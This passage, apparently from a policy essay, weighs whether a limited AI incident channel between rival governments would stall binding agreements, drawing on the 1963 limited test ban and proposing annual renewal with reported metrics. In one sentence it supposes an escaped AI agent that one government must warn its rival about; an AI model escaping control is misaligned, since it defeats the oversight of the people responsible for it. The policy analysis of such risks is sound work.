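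The opposing argument is that a modest agreement can remove the pressure for a stronger one. The limited test ban of 1963 stopped American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which reduced public alarm about radioactive fallout. Both countries kept testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996. An incident channel could have the same effect if leaders presented it as proof that they had dealt with AI risk. Kimmel warns that either government may want a dialogue in order to look responsible or to delay binding rules.

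Delay is riskier with AI than it was with nuclear tests because AI is developing so quickly. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that parallel action may not be enough, in which case the two countries would have to adapt quickly. But a government that waits for a comprehensive treaty may meanwhile have no way to warn its rival about an escaped AI agent. It could begin with warnings and tests while working separately on inspection methods, since these modest steps do not use the chips, inspectors or concessions that a later limit would require.

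Negotiators can also make it harder for a modest agreement to become permanent by default. Elmgren and Koh want provisions for renewing and expanding the incident channel. If the governments had to renew it every year, officials could report how many messages they had exchanged, how long replies had taken and which tests both countries now accepted. They would then have to either extend the arrangement to cover release standards or explain why it should stay as it was.
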